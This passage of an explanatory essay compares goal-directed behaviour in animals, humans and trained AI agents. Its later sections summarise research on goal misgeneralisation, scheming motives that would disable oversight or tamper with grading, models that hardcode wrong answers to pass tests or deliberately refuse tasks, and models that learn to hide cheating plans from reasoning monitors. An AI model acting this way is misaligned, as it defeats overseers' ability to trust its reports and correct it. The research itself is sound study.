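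Representing the present is also different from predicting what actions will lead to. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier study of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented where the discs were on the board, and it used this representation to predict moves, because when researchers altered the representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But the network only had to predict legal moves, so the experiment did not test whether it could compare the results of different moves.

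### Plans that people copy

Human plans may involve less prediction than they seem to. A pupil who compares universities near the end of school may be doing what everyone around her does at that age, rather than working backwards from what she wants in adult life. On one view, nearly all long-term human planning consists of many separate habits, such as saving, booking ahead and making lists, which people learn from one another. Cultures kept these habits because the people who had them did well and others copied them, much as the recipe for manioc spread.

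The main argument for this view is that trial and error is bad at connecting actions with distant results. Bulbs planted in October flower in April, and someone gardening at random would need many years to discover the link, but could copy a neighbour in an afternoon. This argument is weaker than it looks because people can also learn about distant results from books and conversation, and use that knowledge to make a plan that nobody has shown them. Much of the other evidence comes from introspection, which is an unreliable way to find out what causes behaviour.

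The view also confuses where a way of deciding came from with how it works. A pupil whose teacher trained her to write down the likely results of each option before deciding has a socially learned habit, but she consults a model of the world whenever she uses it. A classmate who applies to university because his friends are applying does not consult one. If both learn that the profession they have in mind is about to disappear, she can change her plans straight away, while he will carry on until he sees his friends change theirs.

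## When does behaviour shaped by selection or learning fail?

Behaviour shaped by selection or learning suits the conditions that shaped it, so it may fail when those conditions change. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, consider two explanations for animal decisions that look bad. The animal may be using a rule that works well in its usual surroundings but not in the experiment, or the observer may be wrong about which decision is best and see a failure where there is none.

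### Why the higher average can die out

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One type of plant leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while another always leaves 1.4. The first has the higher average, but it dies out because growth multiplies from year to year.

| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Average offspring per year | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Growth over one wet and one dry year | 3 · 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.4 · 1.4 = 1.96 |
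| Long-run growth factor per year | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 plants after ten wet and ten dry years | 6 | About 837,000 |

The average is misleading because the expected number of plants of the first type rises from 1,000 to about 12 million over 20 years only because a few possible weather sequences contain very many wet years. In 98 per cent of the possible sequences, the second type ends up ahead.

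The long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of the yearly factors. If the population multiplies by l₁ with probability p₁ and by l₂ with probability p₂, it is

G = l₁^p₁ · l₂^p₂

Biologists call it bet-hedging when a type gives up some average success to make its success vary less. A type can do this without knowing anything about the weather.

The argument depends on a drought hitting every plant of the type at once. If each plant had its own weather, about half would do well every year, and the first type would grow by a factor of 1.6. *To maximize or randomize?* describes a model by Brennan and Lo in which such shared risk favours individuals that choose at random. Suppose 70 per cent of years are wet. Every animal must prepare for either a wet or a dry year, and it leaves no offspring if it guesses wrong. A type that always prepares for rain disappears in the first drought. If a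 share f of the type prepares for rain, its growth factor is proportional to f^0.7 · (1 − f)^0.3, which is highest when f is 0.7. People who guess X 70 per cent of the time match the odds in the same way. That habit loses money in the laboratory, though the model does not show that people acquired it through shared risk.

Desert plants hedge against drought by leaving some seeds dormant in the soil. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, a seed that germinates leaves 4.8 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a dormant seed has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. If all the seeds germinate, each leaves 2.4 on average, but the first drought wipes out the type. If none germinate, the type shrinks by a fifth every year. The type grows fastest in the long run if 40 per cent germinate each year. It then multiplies by 2.4 in wet years and 0.48 in dry ones, which amounts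 to about 1.07 a year over the long run.

To see whether real plants do this, Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, used 30 years of records on ten species. They measured how well each species' seeds survived in the soil and how its yield depended on rain, then calculated what share of its seeds should germinate, allowing for competition between seedlings. The predictions explained 69 per cent of the variation between species. Species whose dormant seeds survived better germinated less, as the theory predicts. But the predicted shares were usually too high, possibly because the model leaves out some danger that makes it safer for seeds to stay dormant.

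Even the geometric mean is not a complete measure of success. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 whose long-run growth factor was always 0.95, so all of them would eventually die out. Those with more variable growth were more likely to last 100 generations. A risky strategy can help a population that is otherwise certain to shrink, so which strategy is best depends partly on the time span considered.

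### Inconsistent choices that maximise fitness

Economists' rules of consistency forbid intransitive (circular) preferences and changing one's choice between two options because of an irrelevant third, such as the slime mould's decoy. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can break both rules.

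For example, suppose an animal finds three foods, A, B and C, that take different times to eat. A food's net value is its energy minus the energy the animal could have found elsewhere in the time it takes to eat it. Suppose C appears only when food of all kinds is plentiful, so that a minute spent elsewhere then yields 0.9 units of energy instead of 0.5.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net value when C is absent | Net value when C is present |
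|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | – | 2.1 |

The animal should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so its choices form a circle. When all three are present it should choose B, so adding C changes its choice from A to B even though it does not eat C. The animal can judge from C's presence how much its time is worth. Berg and Gigerenzer mention the opposite possibility, in which poor food now is a sign of scarcity later.

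An extra option can also serve as insurance. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer show that this too can make the best choices circular. For example, a bird might have two days to build up reserves for a cold night. It survives for certain with 5 units of energy, has a 70 per cent chance with 4, and dies with fewer. Food A always supplies 2 units a day. Food B supplies 3 units with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing.

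With only these two foods, the bird should eat A on both days and survive with probability 0.7. If it starts with B, its best chance is 0.6. A third food, C, supplies 5 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If C is available on both days, B becomes the best first choice because the bird can still turn to C on the second day. Eating B first, and C only if B fails, gives the bird a chance of 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 0.64 if it starts with C.

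In both examples, the observer has left out how the options change over time. Foods can persist, vanish or reappear, so what is available now helps predict what will be available later. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, for *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the results are not anomalous, because the animal has more than three options once the chances of appearing and disappearing are included. He is right. An experimenter who sees only the available options and the choice cannot call the animal irrational without first finding out what it expects to happen next.

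Differences in hunger can make a reasonable choice look irrational. An animal trained with a poor option available may have eaten less than the others, so it starts the test with lower energy reserves and has a good reason to choose differently. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined more than 20 studies of people and animals and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence that any individual had intransitive preferences.

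*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* later reported a clearer case in a millimetre-long worm. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm had a consistent ranking and only the group's majority choices were circular. They traced the effect to how odours interact within single sensory neurons. However, they had adjusted the doses until the preferences formed a circle, so worms in the soil may rarely face such a choice.

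### Starlings that pay for useless news

Some choices reduce an animal's success in the experiment, although the rule behind them is a good one. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings two options, each with a different probability of food after a delay. One option signalled straight away whether food was coming. The birds could not use this information, but they strongly preferred that option even when it was less likely to bring food. The preference disappeared when the information came only just before the outcome. Pigeons make a similar mistake, choosing a 20 per cent chance of food with a signal over a 50 per cent chance without one, and extensive training does not correct it.

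In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to find prey and 10 seconds to chase it. The predator can hunt prey that it catches half the time, without knowing in advance which chases will succeed, or prey that it catches a fifth of the time but can tell at once when it will escape.

| Hunting method | Catches per minute |
|---|---|
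| 50 per cent chance, no early news | 60 · 0.5/12 = 2.5 |
| 20 per cent chance, gives up after bad news | 60 · 0.2/(2 + 0.2 · 10) = 3 |
| 20 per cent chance, has to finish the chase | 60 · 0.2/12 = 1 |

The experiment tests a bird under the conditions in the third row, but its preference suits those in the second. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such results support the view that selection shaped the preference, because the same analysis explains both why it exists and when it fails. Their case would be stronger if the birds changed their preference after learning that they could not give up. The pigeons did not improve, which suggests that learning does not easily correct what selection has shaped.

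### Mayflies on solar panels

The starlings lose only some food, but an animal in an evolutionary trap can lose all its offspring. Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the light it reflects. This light is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. For most of the mayflies' history, hardly anything else of that size reflected light this way, so the cue was reliable.

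Gábor Horváth and colleagues (2010) measured how strongly solar panels polarise light and tested in the field how well they attract insects. At the most favourable angle, the panels polarised nearly all the light they reflected, compared with about 30 to 70 per cent for water. Mayflies tried to lay eggs above the panels more often than above less polarising surfaces, including water, and eggs laid on a panel die. Dividing similar panels with white lines, which do not polarise light, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects. This shows that the polarised light attracted the insects, and suggests a way to protect them.

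The panels are also a supernormal stimulus, one that provokes a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. The biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck ran the best-known experiments on such stimuli, using herring gull chicks, in the 1940s. A chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. Tinbergen and Perdeck showed chicks various models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands, which looks nothing like a gull to a human, got about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head.

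The chicks seem to respond to features such as redness, thinness and strong contrast. Selection favoured chicks that pecked at bills rather than at other things in the nest, but no chick lost food by preferring red rods, because nests contained none. A rule can therefore fail for anything that was absent while it evolved, because such failures never harmed the animals that followed it. The gull chick's mistake is harmless outside the laboratory, but the mayfly's is fatal because people have surrounded it with surfaces that attract it more strongly than water does.

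### The wasp that would not stop checking

Philosophers often illustrate blind behaviour with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then pulls the cricket inside. If an observer moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the observer keeps moving the cricket. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour.

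The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced its history in *The Sphex story*. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the repetition in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times with the same result. But wasps he tested from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later experiments, the last published in 1985, also gave mixed results. Keijzer found that cognitive scientists had repeated the simple version for decades without looking at this evidence.

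Even the wasps that keep checking may not be mindless. A burrow can collapse or acquire an intruder while the wasp is outside, and an inspection takes little time, whereas skipping it risks losing the cricket and the egg. A wasp that has just had to retrieve her prey has some reason to check again. After 40 inspections she is certainly wasting effort, but few wasps outside an experiment would have their cricket moved that often. The story shows that some wasps get stuck in a loop under unusual conditions, but not that wasps in general cannot adjust or that insects are automata.

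### What success depends on

Selection or learning can preserve good behaviour only if the present resembles the past in the respects that matter. The mayfly's cue stopped working when the surfaces around it changed. This resemblance is especially hard to maintain when the environment consists of other organisms. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that behaviour in biological interactions is often not at an evolutionary equilibrium. When one side adapts, it changes the problem for the other, so a good response may be out of date by the time it becomes common.

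Selection and learning also fail when consequences go unobserved or come too late to affect what spreads. Learning works poorly when harm takes years to appear, as with cyanide in manioc, or when a learner stops sampling an option after one unlucky result. Selection does little to remove the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, because the disease usually begins in middle age, after most carriers who want children have had them.

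Finally, behaviour shaped by selection or learning can fail when what the process rewards stops matching the goal. Sweetness was a good proxy for energy until people made calorie-free sweeteners. Melioration, which shifts behaviour toward whichever option currently has the higher return, works until choices start to change the returns. Trained AI systems can acquire the wrong goals when what earned reward in training is no longer what their designers want. A cultural practice spreads when people copy it, whether or not it helps them have children. Enquist and colleagues note that many cultural traits have spread rapidly even though they reduce reproduction. Such traits fail by the standard of fitness, but they may still give the people who adopt them what they want.

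### One step back, two steps forward

Even in a stable environment with perfect feedback, selection may miss the best solution. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described natural selection as a machine that accepts every improvement as it comes and cannot wait for a better one. Selection cannot favour a mutation for the benefit it would bring in combination with another that does not yet exist. A planner, by contrast, can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, for example by living on a student's income to qualify for a better job.

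Selection favours traits that raise fitness now, which can leave a population vulnerable when conditions change. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) followed a population of checkerspot butterflies in Nevada whose caterpillars had traditionally fed on a small native plant. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain on which more caterpillars survived, and over several decades the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on the plantain. In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Tall grass then shaded the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth, and the population died out. The butterflies could have survived if some had kept using the native plant, which grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect.

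Elster's contrast applies to the shaping process, not to the behaviour it produces. A dormant seed gives up a chance to reproduce this year in return for safety later, and a squirrel buries nuts that it could eat. Selection can produce such patience if patient individuals in earlier generations left more descendants. A Q-learning agent can also learn to accept a loss for a later reward if it has experienced the whole sequence often enough. Elster accepted that animals can do this in particular situations, but he thought only humans had a general ability to do it in new ones.

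Selection can also cross some of the gaps that Elster thought it could not. Suppose two mutations together give a bacterium 20 per cent more offspring, but either one alone gives it 5 per cent fewer. If each mutation occurs once in a million births, selection removes the carriers of a single mutation almost as fast as they appear, leaving about 20 per million of each kind. A population of a billion still contains 40,000 of these carriers, and one of their offspring will acquire the other mutation about every 25 generations. In a population of a thousand, the same calculation gives about 25 million generations, though a harmful mutation can also become common by chance in a group that small.

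Arthur Covert and colleagues (2013) tested how much such detours matter by letting computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers prevented all harmful mutations in some populations. These populations ended up less fit than the ones in which harmful mutations could occur, because some of those mutations had been intermediate steps towards complex abilities. The programs are far simpler than organisms, but the researchers could track every mutation, which nobody can do in a real population.

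A series of small improvements can also make things worse overall. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes yeast cells carrying a virus that made them produce a poison. Selection acted on both the viruses inside each cell and the cells themselves, and the yeast that evolved was less fit than its ancestors. Each new type can beat the one it replaces and still lose to an earlier one, as in rock-paper-scissors.

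It isn't clear how common this is. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that laboratory populations of *E. coli* have kept gaining fitness for more than 60,000 generations. In hundreds of contests between 21 samples from one of these populations, researchers found no significant departure from a simple ranking. But *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found that the results of contests between some bacterial strains differed by around 20 per cent from what a simple ranking predicts. A strain's fitness can depend on which rivals are present and how common they are, so the changes that increase fitness need not stay the same.

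### How planners go wrong

A planner can avoid the mayfly's mistake by finding out what a solar panel is, without generations of selection. But planning can fail when the forecast is wrong. Suppose someone pays 5 now for what she believes is an even chance of getting 20. She expects to gain 5 on average, but if the true chance is one in five, she will lose 1 on average. She can make this mistake because she is willing to accept a loss now for a later gain. A learner that repeats only actions that have already been rewarded would not have made the bet.

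Comparing more options can make such errors worse. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called the problem the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, and a manager estimates each one's value with a random error whose standard deviation is €1 million. Her estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but she picks the project with the highest one, which will average about €1.5 million. With only three projects, it would average about €0.85 million. Choosing this way favours projects she has overrated. She can correct for this by trusting high estimates less, but she needs a record of how earlier estimates turned out to know how much less.

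People who deliberate can also make a series of choices that each seem to serve their concerns but together serve them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses such series and connects them with addiction and environmental destruction. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), a man wears a device that gives him a tiny electric current. Each week he can turn the dial up by one of 1,000 steps and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week it seems reasonable to take the money. By the end he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start.

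His preferences are circular, like those in the food example, but here they do him real harm. He can avoid it by deciding in advance where to stop and keeping to that decision. That means turning down $10,000 for a change he cannot feel, although he would take the money if he deliberated afresh each week.

People also spend too much effort and money keeping their options open. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely had people play computer games in which they earned money by clicking behind doors. When neglected doors threatened to disappear, players spent effort and money to keep them available, even if they had little interest in them. Such a habit might exist because, as with the winter bird, an option that is not worth choosing today can be valuable insurance if things go badly, but in the games it mostly wasted clicks. A follow-up study with nine options found that players gave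 up the inferior ones more readily when the differences between the options were easier to see.

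## What do trained AI agents pursue?

Reinforcement learning, like natural selection, favours policies that do well, however they work internally. A successful agent may represent the reward and try to raise it, or it may pursue something that correlated with high reward in training. It may also have no goal, only responses that suited the training tasks. Training scores alone can't distinguish these agents, which may behave very differently in new situations.

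### Bottle caps and optimisers

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished an agent's design objectives, which its makers or natural selection shaped it to do well at, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. An ant that removes corpses from its nest serves a design objective without wanting the nest to be clean.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A bottle cap holds water in because people optimised its shape, but the cap is not an optimiser, since it doesn't search for ways to hold water in. They called a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its developers used in training.

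*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a forum post from the same period by a machine-learning researcher, asks whether training tends to turn systems that, like bottle caps, are not optimisers into ones that are. Its example is a program that learns to classify images as accurately as possible. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. A program that pursued accuracy for its own sake would, if it could, replace the test with one containing only one kind of image, and then score 100 per cent. The researcher had not seen ordinary classifiers do this, even when they could.

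The post also gives the counterargument that the simplest solution to a complex task may be a program that contains a planner. Researchers have since found planning inside a few networks, including the Sokoban agent, but finding it doesn't establish what goal the planning serves.

### Does an agent aim at its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the natural guess that trained AI agents aim at reward. Reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the training algorithm then strengthens whatever computation led to the action. This can happen without the agent knowing that reward exists.

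Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A reward optimiser that developers reward for eating pizza will skip the pizza when it can get the reward anyway. Like the experiment that separates a rat's food from the bell, this definition is about what an agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without representing reward.

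In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, learns from winning and then searches for moves it expects to win.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because a training algorithm can maximise reward while the policy it produces aims at something else. Turner's argument shows that this is possible, but not that it always happens. An agent that came to understand its training and aimed at reward would score well, so training would preserve that aim. Evidence of cheating doesn't settle the question either, because a language model that writes the expected test results into its code may be aiming at reward or only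 at making tests pass.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of agents that kept their skills in new situations but pursued the wrong goal. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

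When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had required the same behaviour. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a mistake in the reward, because the reward was correctly given for getting the coin.

The agent's run could be explained equally well by a goal of moving right or a goal of reaching the end wall. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the agent combined an actor, which chose its moves, with a critic, which estimated reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore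 learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single answer to what the whole program valued.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good policy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

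Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's method of comparing explanations of a system as an agent or a device to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. They stress that goal misgeneralisation does not require mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun results show that "go right" predicts the agent's behaviour, but they do not show that the network represents this goal or searches for ways to achieve it.

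### Why training can miss a wrong goal

The CoinRun failure is easy to reduce once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a different algorithm corrected the agent by continuing to learn on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels.

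Small variations do not always work. In a maze where the cheese was always near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Developers of more complex systems may also not know which features to vary.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly then earns an average return at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at some distance ε from the best possible result, so it can produce this agent if α is no larger than ε.

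For example, suppose an agent loses 0.8 whenever the cheese is away from the corner, which happens in one training maze in 1,000. Its average loss in training is 0.0008, so it passes if any result within 0.01 of the best is acceptable. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of later mazes, its average loss rises to 0.72.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, the gap between what an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. The agent trains on levels that an adversary picks to make its regret as large as possible. The adversary would keep picking levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the corner-seeking agent would lose 0.8 every time and training would not produce such an agent. They prove that an agent within ε of the best result under this method is also within ε of the optimum for any mixture of the available levels.

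The proof assumes that developers can train on the rare levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but some agents trained with them still pursued the wrong goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train AI systems in several stages, so a system's goals may depend on more than its latest reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one target each, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one target and then a second. The researchers then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

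Each agent's choices fitted a ranking, even though training had never required the agents to choose between such objects. Brown and Young gave every object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. Training would not have penalised circular preferences, so the consistency must have come from how the networks generalised.

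The rankings showed that agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second that lacked them. A feature shared by both targets gained value and limited how much value the other features gained. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would tend to value blackness less than if its first target had not been a cross. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

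The networks were small and their task was narrow, and a ranking that predicts an agent's choices need not exist inside the agent. But the experiment shows that an agent can have stable preferences that no stage of training rewarded.

### Three motives for the same code

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris asked which motivations would lead an AI to act in training in ways that preserve those motivations. They grouped the best candidates into three kinds. Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence on the AI's behaviour, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges are mixtures of narrower aims that together earned high reward.

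Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and one test is faulty, so correct code fails it. To earn the 1, the model must add a line that returns the wrong answer the test expects. A model with any of the three motives would add this line and earn 1.

| What the model wants | Why it adds the line | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passing earns reward | Tamper with the grading if it gets the chance |
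| Long-term power | A high score keeps its motives in place | Disable oversight when it expects to succeed |
| Passing tests and pleasing users | Passing is one of its aims | Cheat on tests and flatter users, but rarely try anything new |

To distinguish these models, developers would need a situation where the motives call for different actions, rather than more tasks of the same kind. For example, they could offer a model a high score now in exchange for withdrawing it from use afterwards. A model that pursues only reward on the current task should accept, while one that pursues long-term power should refuse. The result is harder to interpret if the model doubts that the offer is real.

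According to a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The post also predicts that motivations will change during use if AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate, much as culture changes human motives. The model is therefore useful as a list of possibilities, but it doesn't include measured probabilities for them.

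### How training breaks a tie

If several motives earn the same reward, other influences must decide between them, including which was more common to begin with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simple case in which a model is a mixture of fixed policies and training changes only how often it uses each one. Let wᵢ be the probability of policy i, rᵢ its average reward and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), standard policy-gradient training changes the adjustable number ηᵢ at the rate

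dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

For two policies i and j that both earn r, subtracting one rate from the other gives

d ln(wᵢ/wⱼ)/dt = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (r − R̄)

If two policies both earn the highest reward, r, and some worse policy is still in use, r exceeds the average reward, R̄, so the more common of the two pulls further ahead. Suppose policies with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 start at 40, 20 and 40 per cent. The average reward is 0.6, and the logarithm of the ratio between the first two initially grows at a rate of 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between equally fit types stays constant. Here it grows because the factor wᵢ gives the more common policy a larger adjustment for the same advantage in reward.

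Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model with two such policies. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers only for questions labeled A.

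The model began to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent. On B questions it fell from 40 per cent to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. Training had selected a policy of refusing half the questions, without making the model worse at answering them. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

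In a version with dates, training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. The researchers deliberately built these policies into the model, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

### Do language models choose consistently?

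Tests of ordinary language models give mixed results. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models answered more consistently, and the largest showed circular preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted functions can also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, so they are not empty in the way Shah's was.

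However, the models chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. A model could answer consistently because it has learned which outcomes people tend to describe favourably, and still not act to bring any of them about. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that preferences measured this way can depend on details of the question, such as whether the model has to choose one of the options.

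Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested models more broadly, with questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields. The more advanced models did better than people on many tests of scientific reasoning and decision-making biases, but worse on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. In game theory, most models did worse than people, who scored 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only model to beat them, Google's text-bison, scored 0.78, and the weakest scored 0.36.

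These scores depend heavily on what the benchmark counts as rational. It gives credit for defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, but for efficient results, which require cooperation, in an endlessly repeated one. A model that cooperates in both loses marks in the first, although it may consistently value the other player's payoff. Some of the psychology scores come from models' descriptions of themselves, such as whether they enjoy hard thinking, which may not match their behaviour. Zhou and colleagues warn that the models' training data may also have included the tests. Newer systems have since overtaken the tested models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, so the low game scores are poor evidence about current ones.

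*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. The models worked in a simulated world of blocks, on tasks such as building a tall tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The researchers tested separately the skills these tasks require, then predicted how well each model would do if it used them fully. Suppose random choices would produce a tower 20 units high, and full use of a model's skills would produce one 30 units high. If the model builds a tower of 26 units, it has achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement.

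Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. Each model's shortfall was fairly similar across tasks, so it seems to be more than noise. But combining skills may require a further skill that the separate tests don't measure, in which case some of the shortfall is a lack of ability. The prompt supplied the goal, so the study doesn't show what a model would pursue without instructions.

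### What stated reasoning shows

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer, so it may not reveal their goals. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice with reasons that did not mention the pattern.

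Models trained to reason at length often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in six environments that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

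A model's later explanation of how it reached an answer can also describe the wrong process. When Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

Written reasoning can still be informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second language model to look for cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught much more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, and that reasoning sometimes included an explicit plan to cheat. When the researchers heavily penalised such plans in training, the model learned to cheat without writing them down. Reasoning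 is therefore better evidence if training has not rewarded or punished its content.

It also matters whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a long calculation or a plan with many steps is harder to complete without writing some of it down. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. It found that answers depended strongly on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

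If a model states a plan to cheat and then cheats, that is good evidence that it represents a goal, but reasoning that mentions no such plan is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Even explicit reasoning may leave the deeper motive unclear. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models that consider whether they are in training and what the grader is likely to reward. A model might reason this way because it wants reward, or because it wants a high score as a means to some other goal.

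### Harm without intent

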